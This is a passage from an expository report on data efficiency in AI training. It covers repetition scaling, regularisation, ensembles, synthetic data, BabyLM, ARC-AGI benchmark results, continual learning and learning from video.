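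They fitted a formula in which every repeat is worth a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. The constant R\*, fitted at about 15, determines how quickly repeats lose their value. With R\* at 15, four passes are worth 3.7U tokens of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5U, and endless repetition would be worth no more than 16U.

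The formula fails at the extremes. It implies that repetition never does harm, but a network that sees the same text too often overfits. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs and suggested that better regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) might prevent it.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested that suggestion. It starts from the premise that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows about fourfold, so developers will eventually have more compute than they can use on fresh text. The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person takes in by adulthood, and placed no limit on compute.

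The baseline was the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model, with the best number of epochs for each size. This soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The first improvement was stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as models grew.

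The second improvement was an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random values and train separately. Averaging their predictions cancels some of their individual mistakes. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
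| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, many very large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite model size, and the last one also assumes infinitely many models. The best ensemble that was actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as training on 3.75 times as much data. Running five models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but a single model can be trained to keep most of the benefit. One model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models its own size, kept 83% of that ensemble's gain.

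A further experiment started from Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, and continued its training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for the original recipe, which used 73 billion tokens. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of the gain came from a weak baseline. Updating the parameters after smaller groups of examples raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens, and the 73-billion-token run did not use this change.

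### Contests and newer recipes

Slowrun is an open contest in which entrants train on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) uses transformers with 1.8 billion parameters. It saves a copy of the network every two epochs, then makes the next parameter updates much larger to push the network towards a different solution. Each later copy also learns to imitate the probabilities predicted by the one before it. A final step sets how much weight each copy's prediction gets. Unusually, the text passes through ten of the 30 layers five times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

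An ensemble of eight ordinary models was about 10 times as data-efficient as nanochat, a standard open-source recipe. The new method raised that to 12 times with the same number of epochs and to 12.9 times with 960 epochs. The final gain was about 16 times when measured by three question-answering tests instead of loss. The best version of the 256-epoch model runs 128 networks for every token, although 16 do almost as well.

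Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that some earlier recipes for limited data got worse with more compute. On 100 million tokens, a recipe with fixed weight decay reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. The researchers fitted rules for raising weight decay with model size and number of epochs, and added ensembles. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 at the same budget and just under 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP, where the loss was still falling.

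Other researchers have tried diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Early comparisons suggested that these models learn more from scarce text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced that result with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. The diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. When they trained both models with strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, which they consider comparable because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound. Most of the apparent advantage had come from poor regularisation of the ordinary model. Hiding some of the input also helped ordinary models, but only as much as training on about 1.3 times as much data would.

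### Child-sized training sets

BabyLM is a yearly competition that aims to close the data-efficiency gap between human and machine language learners (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the training corpus to 100 million words in one standard track and 10 million in the other. The smaller limit corresponds to between one and a half and five years of childhood. Entrants in that track may train a model on at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats, or ten passes through a full-sized corpus, so they can't use compute as freely as Slowrun entrants.

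Test scores show more concretely than loss what models learn from so little text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 2026. The models chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions about everyday physical actions they scored 36% to 41%, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing. When a passage described objects moving from place to place, the models worked out where the objects ended up only 17% to 29% of the time. A young child who has heard a similar amount of language finds this easy, although the child has also watched and handled real objects.

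Progress has come in small steps. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the most consistent gains in the first competition came from changes to architecture, training objectives, data preparation and training settings. Ordering the training material, as a school curriculum does, brought a significant improvement in one case. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese contest with a limit of 102 million words, in which the winning model also learned to predict how characters are pronounced.

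The second competition added a track with images, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in that track outperformed the baselines. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the senses explain human data efficiency, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience and the organisers blamed the difficulty of combining images and text in current architectures.

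The leading 2026 entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system from Zhejiang University that read the literature, designed the experiments and ran them. The entry scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The lead is narrow, but it shows that AI systems can already do research on data efficiency at the level of the people in this contest.

### Whether the gains hold at larger sizes

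Most of these experiments used fewer than 2 billion parameters and fewer than 2 billion tokens, so it matters how the gains change with scale. Some results are encouraging. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the estimated fivefold advantage held at all four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues found that hiding input reduced loss more in larger models, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

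In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found a less favourable trend. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and measured how much a repeated token was worth compared with a fresh one. The relative value of repeated tokens fell as models grew and as the amount of fresh text per parameter rose. Their formula replaces the constant R\* with a value that shrinks as models and datasets grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula implies that a dataset repeated endlessly is worth as much as a fresh dataset about five times its size for a model with 600 million parameters, and about two and a half times its size for a model with 7 billion. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, repetition would add about 10%. That last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the models they trained and could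 easily be wrong by a large factor.

In Muennighoff and colleagues' test at 8.7 billion parameters, four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text. This is only partly reassuring, because the test used about five fresh tokens per parameter, and repetition helps most when fresh text is scarce relative to the model. The ratio of data to model size also reconciles much of the other evidence. Xu and colleagues enlarged the model but not the dataset, so data became scarcer relative to the model and better regularisation mattered more. Frontier developers have usually enlarged both.

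The compute required is another obstacle. Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 million tokens call for a model with 5 million parameters and about 3 × 10^15 FLOP. Baron and colleagues' largest budget was about 33,000 times that. The same multiple for 100 trillion tokens would be 10^32 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI expected power and chips to allow about 2 × 10^29 by 2030. Baron and colleagues also estimate that a second ensemble member becomes worth training at about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of training tokens. As a rule of thumb, that gives 7 × 10^28 FLOP for 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^30 for 100 trillion. Since they never used more than 400 million tokens, these are guesses at the order of magnitude.

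Developers will therefore be able to use these methods on a small, valuable dataset, such as a collection of medical records, long before they can use them on the whole web. This is useful because specialised records are the scarcest kind of data. But the methods would still leave models far less data-efficient than humans. If the Slowrun gain of 12.9 times carried over in full to frontier models, a 50,000-fold gap would shrink to about 4,000-fold. Researchers also cannot multiply the gains from different papers, because the methods share techniques and the baselines differ.

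### Turning compute into data

Developers can also use models to write new training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 164,000 web documents (about 200 million tokens). They had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each one up to 32 times as an encyclopedia article. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites, and tested it only on real web text. Its loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much real data. More rewrites would probably have added little.

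They got more from the same number of generations by building "megadocs". One method joins all the rewrites of a document end to end, with the original last, and worked as well as having 1.64 times as much data. The other splits the original into pieces and inserts a short explanation of how each piece leads to the next, and worked as well as having 1.80 times as much. The rewrites on their own contained about 18 times as many tokens as the originals but helped only as much as 50% more real text would have. This may still be worthwhile for a developer with spare compute and no more documents.

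These figures probably overstate what a frontier developer would gain. The model that wrote the new text was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the smaller model. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole effect, partly because the gains were larger when the model trained on the new text was more capable. But a developer of the most capable model has no better model to write its training text. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and their formula predicts that such text is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. That may reflect the weakness of the model that wrote the paraphrases as much as a limit on paraphrasing.

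Training on model output can also make models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. A model's samples tend to leave out rare things. If a phrase should occur once in a million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of missing it, and a new model trained only on that sample can't learn it. Each later generation loses more, and errors accumulate too. The risk is greatest when synthetic text replaces real text over several generations without quality checks.

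Mixing in real text changes the result. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a teacher model with 300 million parameters generated new text, and a new student model of the same size trained on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student did much better than its teacher and matched the estimated limit for a single well-regularised model of any size, even though the teacher had no additional information about the world. One explanation for the improvement is that learning from another model works like a small ensemble, because the student combines the patterns its teacher found with those it finds itself. Mandal and colleagues add that a teacher's full set of probabilities is more informative than the correct token alone, because it shows which other tokens were nearly right.

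Filtering is another safeguard. Dwarkesh describes RL as synthetic data generation of this kind, because a program picks out the correct attempts and so gives the model information it lacked. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue for building examples from sources that are correct by design, such as formal proofs and graphs of verified facts. They say that training on text generated freely by language models often leads to collapse or to gains that soon level off. The experiments with mixed data show that collapse is avoidable, but the gains from rewriting did level off, which gives some support to that part of their warning.

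When no program can check an answer, developers have to rely on human reviewers or another model, and any mistakes the reviewers or model make enter the training data. Synthetic text also can't supply new observations. A thousand rewrites of a chemistry textbook may help a model understand the chemistry, but they won't contain the results of experiments no one has run.

### Whether inefficient training matters

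A company may not care how much data a model needs. Dwarkesh imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training that person would make no sense, because it would take most of a lifetime and produce someone who can work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a model on all of those repositories and then run as many copies as customers will pay for.

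The strength of this argument depends on how often people use the skill. If teaching a model a task costs $100 million, the training adds only 10 cents per use over a billion uses, which is trivial for most professional work. Over a thousand uses it adds $100,000 each time, so hiring a person is cheaper. Much of what programmers, analysts and accountants do is common enough to keep the training cost per use low. Dwarkesh takes the growth in AI companies' revenue as evidence that models that can do common tasks are worth a great deal, even if they learn less efficiently than humans.

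The counter-argument is that developers can't prepare a model for every task. Some tasks are too rare to justify the cost, such as a procedure that only one company uses. Others don't exist until after training, so no amount of spending can prepare a model for them. Automation reached bank tellers and travel agents long before modern AI because so much of their work was predictable, but Dwarkesh thinks that people in many jobs, including software engineering, face problems every day that are far from anything in the training data.

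How much this limits AI depends on the kind of unfamiliar problem. Many are new combinations of familiar parts, and a model with broad enough training may handle them without further examples. Others depend on facts that a worker discovers only on the job, such as why a particular customer's system keeps failing. To solve these, the model has to learn from a few observations while it works, and spreading its original training cost over more users doesn't help.

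## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and learning after deployment

Ordinary exams are a poor guide to how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, because its training may have covered very similar questions. Researchers therefore have to write new tasks and keep them secret. They invent puzzles, test the model on rules that appear in no published example, or put it into a game without explaining the controls or the goal.

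The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, a series started by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019. For several years, low scores on ARC-AGI were standard evidence that language models couldn't handle anything truly new. By December 2026, AI systems had scored above 90% on all three versions, and the dispute was now about how they did it.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

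Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone doesn't count, because a developer can produce it with enough practice data. A program that plays chess better than anyone after millions of practice games may be less intelligent, in this sense, than a child who plays badly after one afternoon. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the same idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

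This is a harder target than OpenAI's, which concerns economically valuable work. A model that could do every office job after training on a billion examples of each would meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. However, the ARC tests don't count pretraining, so they measure few-shot learning rather than sample efficiency over a whole lifetime.

To keep the comparison with people fair, the tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist when they move and that one shape can be inside another. Nearly everyone has this knowledge from early childhood.

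### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new grid.

A simple puzzle in this style might have three example pairs. In the first, the input has a blue ring and a blue L on a black background, and the inside of the ring is yellow in the output. The second has rings of several sizes, all yellow inside in the output. In the third, the ring has a gap and its inside stays black. The test grid contains a closed, irregular outline and a spiral, neither of which appears in the examples. The solver has to work out that a black cell turns yellow if blue cells cut it off from the edge of the grid. The inside of the outline therefore turns yellow, while the spiral stays as it is because its inside connects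 to the outside. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely raised scores, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models that answer without intermediate reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose when developers let systems do more work on each puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 wrote out long chains of thought, and entrants in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% by briefly training a model on each puzzle's examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

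The cost fell even faster than the scores rose. In June 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. That system scored 43% at a cost that *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts at around $400 per puzzle. Less than two years later, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% at $0.17 per puzzle, less than 1/2,000 of the earlier cost. The Gemini figures come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey that estimates human labour at $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle. The survey concludes that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable results, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Flash is an exception.

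ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires solvers to apply several rules in sequence or to work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. A more expensive system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, when the next-best entry, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2% at $15.72. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions, at a cost Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In the 2026 contest, whose winning programs can run offline, four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

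### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

In a game labelled cd82, for instance, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. To win, the player must line up the container and dip it so that the result matches a small picture in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified the rotating key by its fourth move and the pouring key by its sixth, but never combined the two into a plan. Other failures came from false analogies. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, an arcade game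 with a paddle and a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. People as a group can therefore solve all the games, but a typical person can't. For each level, the score compares the number of actions an AI system took, a, with the number taken by one of the better human players, h:

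level score = (h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs four times as many scores about 6%. The run stops once a system has used five times the human median number of actions. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a system that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At launch, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they did badly even on the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

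Scores rose within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The table's "Reasoning preserved" column is for runs in which the software kept a model's reasoning from one move to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers this change in detail.

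| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
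| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

Because the formula is squared, halving the number of actions quadruples the score, which makes the rise look more sudden than it was. But a system that solved only tutorials would still score near the bottom of the scale, so the models must have learned to finish whole games.

They did so at great expense. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 secret games, or roughly $340 a game. At the wage rate in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a person playing for 20 minutes, the longest session the designers intended, would cost about $6. The score is based on the number of moves, not the computation used to choose them, so a model can match people's efficiency on this measure while using far more resources. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,000) than at medium ($48,000), because better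 moves made the games shorter.

### New skills or a familiar genre

When the games came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's analyses of the later runs support his view. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra, and GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

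Sceptics reply that developers trained their models on similar tasks. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the secret test is unfamiliar to the model. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. In one of the Foundation's tests, Gemini 3 named a puzzle's colours correctly, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC data to match the numbers to the colours.

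The evidence from the games is mixed. The Foundation made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so memorising the public games would help little. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though no one can tell from the test what data Anthropic used.

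People benefit from knowing a genre too. Someone who has played many video games will press every key to see what it does and look for a picture of the goal. The disagreement is about how far such habits carry over to other kinds of tasks, and a test of only small grid games can't measure that.

Very narrow systems can also do well on the grid puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the puzzles as images and reached 60.4% with a network trained only on the puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a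 tiny fraction of a cent each. None of these systems could do an unrelated task such as drafting a letter, so doing well on the test doesn't prove that a system can learn in general. But they show that a system can learn from very few examples without training on trillions of tokens, at least in a domain this narrow.

Failing the test proves even less. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% or 38.3% depending on whether the software kept its reasoning. In spring 2026, the results looked like good evidence that transformers can't explore and plan in unfamiliar surroundings, but six months later models trained with broadly the same methods were doing both.

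The results therefore weaken the case that AGI needs a breakthrough in few-shot learning, but only for tasks with quick feedback and a clear win condition. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models automate only fields where they have broad background knowledge and a program can check the answer. The Foundation's next test, due in early 2027, is meant to measure whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

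### Learning inside the context window

GPT-6 Astra's parameters didn't change while it played. It learned each game through its context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Before every move, the software supplied a record of the game so far, so a discovery on move 4 could affect move 40. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020.

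In-context learning is fast, because a single example may be enough, and it can't damage what the model already knows. But it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window, and the model has to process that text again whenever it uses it. Training, which changes the model's parameters, usually takes many examples, but afterwards the skill is available in every conversation and takes up no space in the context window.

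The largest context windows hold one million to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. An employee who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for eight hours a day would take in two million tokens in about 94 working days. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would produce that many in 11 hours. For anything longer, the software has to delete or summarise old material.

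How well it does this can matter as much as the model. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move, so it repeatedly had to work out what it had already understood. OpenAI then ran the model with software that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material when the context window filled up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of the game cd82, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. The title credits the two settings with tripling the score, but OpenAI's 38.3% is about five times the official 7.8%, so the two runs probably differed in other ways too. Chollet accepted general settings like these as fair, provided that every customer can use them and developers report them.

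On long jobs, summaries can leave out details that matter later, because the model writes them before it is clear what will be needed. An agent doing a company's accounts might drop a remark made in January that explains a discrepancy in June. One remedy is to keep the complete record outside the context window and let the model search it. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC contest with an agent that uses code to search everything it has seen and done.

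### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could avoid the limits of the context window by updating a model's parameters as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older abilities. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer cites some evidence that larger language models may suffer from it more.

A network with only two parameters, p and q, is enough to show how it happens.

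1. An old task requires p + q = 2. Training starts with both at zero and adjusts them equally, so it ends at p = 1 and q = 1.
2. A new task requires p = 3. Training on the new task alone raises p to 3 and leaves q at 1, since q has no effect on the error.
3. The sum is now 4, so the network fails the old task. The algorithm had no reason to prevent this, because none of the examples it was using came from the old task.
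4. Training on both tasks together would have found p = 3 and q = −1, which satisfies both.

The network had enough capacity for both skills but lost one because of the order in which the examples arrived. In a large model, each parameter contributes to thousands of abilities, and nobody can easily tell which ones a given update will harm.

The usual solution is to mix old data with the new, which follows from the last step of the example. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. People don't have to relearn how to drive when they learn to park. One explanation is that the brain has two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus quickly stores new experiences in patterns with little overlap, and the neocortex changes slowly.

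### Ways to keep what a model learns

**External memory** does not change the model's parameters. Software saves facts or notes in a database and puts the relevant ones back into the context window. Chatbots use this to remember details about their users. It suits facts better than skills, since a model has to read its notes again each time and may fail to retrieve the right one.

**Small weight updates** reduce the risk of forgetting because the original model stays frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers train a small add-on to each large table of parameters. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million numbers, while an add-on made from two strips of 10,000 by 8 has only 160,000. The system in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) trains such an add-on for each puzzle. It creates extra examples by changing how the grids are represented, trains on them briefly, and then compares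 candidate answers across several versions of the puzzle. The system learns during use, but what it learns from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next. LoRA also has too little capacity for a large change of skill.

Some designs copy the brain's division of labour between **fast and slow memory**. In Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, a small memory network runs beside a frozen main model and updates its own parameters when it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to components that update at different rates. Transformer notes that researchers have tried continual learning for decades, but in models far smaller than any a company would release.

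**Continual backpropagation** is the approach of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each parameter should change. The continual version also tracks how useful each unit in the network is, and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to random starting values. Networks that train for a very long time tend to lose the ability to learn anything new, and the resets keep part of the network able to learn.

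That loss is a different problem from forgetting. Resetting idle units frees capacity for new knowledge, but ordinary updates can still overwrite what the busy units have learned. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. That is far beyond any system that has used the method so far.

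Sutton and Javed argue more broadly that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep correcting the approximation. They call this the big world hypothesis. It is a convincing reason to expect a fixed model to go out of date, but a weaker reason to think that the corrections must be made in the parameters, since old information can also be corrected with a search engine, a set of notes or a new model every few months.

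ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* allows a rough comparison of these approaches on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent that carried updated weights from game to game scored 63.1% at a cost of $4,788. Another that saved confirmed knowledge in a text file scored 43.9% for $1,406. A third wrote a working copy of each game in Python, checked it and used it to plan, and scored 99% for $400. These scores aren't enough to rank the methods, because the researchers reported them themselves and used different underlying models, and the public games are easier than the secret ones. But they don't suggest that an agent has to change its weights to learn a game.

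### What Anthropic staff predicted for 2026

In June 2025, Dwarkesh called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

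Whether that came true depends on what counts as satisfying. If it means a model whose parameters keep improving with use, without losing older skills, the year's main results on unfamiliar tasks don't qualify, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra learned the ARC games from notes and preserved reasoning. A user's correction also still disappears unless software stores it. If it means agents that can pick up an unfamiliar task and build on what they discover over hundreds of steps, there was more progress in 2026 than most sceptics expected.

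Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI predicted this second outcome, arguing that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning without a separate solution. The ARC results fit that view for tasks that take a person minutes. They are much weaker evidence about jobs where useful knowledge builds up over months, because a game of at most 20 minutes gives a model very little to remember.

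## Learning from video, robots and other natural data

People never write down most of what they know about the physical world. A baker can feel when dough has had enough kneading but could hardly describe the feeling well enough for a beginner to use. Transformer similarly points out that even a language model trained on every book about cars can't drive one.

Many researchers who want AI to learn from natural data think a system that has learned how actions change the world will also plan office work better, because tasks like launching a product in a new market depend on predicting the effects of each step. If they are right, a model that learns mainly from text will stay weak at long, open-ended work, however large it gets.

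The usual reply is that a system could qualify as AGI without physical skills such as loading a dishwasher, because most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Programmers, lawyers and mathematicians, for example, do nearly all their work in words and symbols. Nearly everyone agrees that robots need physical data, but people disagree about whether such data also improves reasoning on non-physical tasks.

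### How much natural data there is

There is more video than text. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, or 2.6 times the indexed web. But any such conversion depends heavily on how finely the video is sampled. In their own experiments, the researchers kept one frame every five seconds, at about 576 tokens per frame, so an hour of video came to about 415,000 tokens. At 24 frames a second, the same hour would be about 50 million tokens.

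Most of those extra tokens would add little, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) measured this redundancy in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They had a model predict a video frame from one a fraction of a second earlier. Revealing 10% of the later frame removed 90% of the error on the parts that stayed hidden.

Adding new videos has diminishing returns as well. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) increased a training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, and average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one point. Selecting the more useful scenes from a large YouTube collection raised it by 1.4 points.

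Video also leaves out the actions that cause what it shows. Footage of a car slowing down doesn't record how hard the driver pressed the brake. A robot has to learn which command produces which movement, and data that records both is scarce. Nvidia's video generator Cosmos trained on 20 million hours of video. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 public robot datasets and had only 6,692 hours of data that included the robots' actions. A child awake for ten hours a day has that much experience before the age of two.

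### Generating the next frame

One way to learn from video is to train a network to predict what comes next in full detail, similar to how language models are pretrained. Video generators such as Cosmos and Google's Veo work roughly this way.

1. An encoder cuts the frames into small patches and compresses them into tokens, which here are short lists of numbers.
2. The network takes in the tokens for the frames so far, often with a written instruction.
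3. It produces tokens for the next frames. Some networks do this one token at a time, like a language model. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a plausible picture remains.
4. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels.

If the network also takes in an action, such as "turn left", it becomes a generative world model. An agent can use the model to try out an action in predicted video before taking it in the real world.

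Predicting every pixel is hard partly because a video has far too many possible next frames to list. A language model has roughly 100,000 possible next tokens, whereas the number of possible colour images of just 256 by 256 pixels has about 473,000 digits.

Simply predicting a value for each pixel creates another problem. Suppose a white car on a black road is equally likely to turn left or right. A pixel in the left-hand lane will be 1 (white) if the car turns left and 0 (black) if it turns right. If the network predicts the value p and training penalises the squared error, the expected penalty is:

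½(1 − p)² + ½p²

This is lowest at p = ½, which is grey. The best prediction is therefore a faint car in both lanes, although the real car will be in only one. Aw and colleagues report that their model makes blurry predictions of this kind when the future is uncertain.

Diffusion avoids the blur by sampling one possible future, but it still uses a lot of computation to generate details that nobody can predict and few tasks require, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

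### Predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the scene and ignores the pixels. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video in this way:

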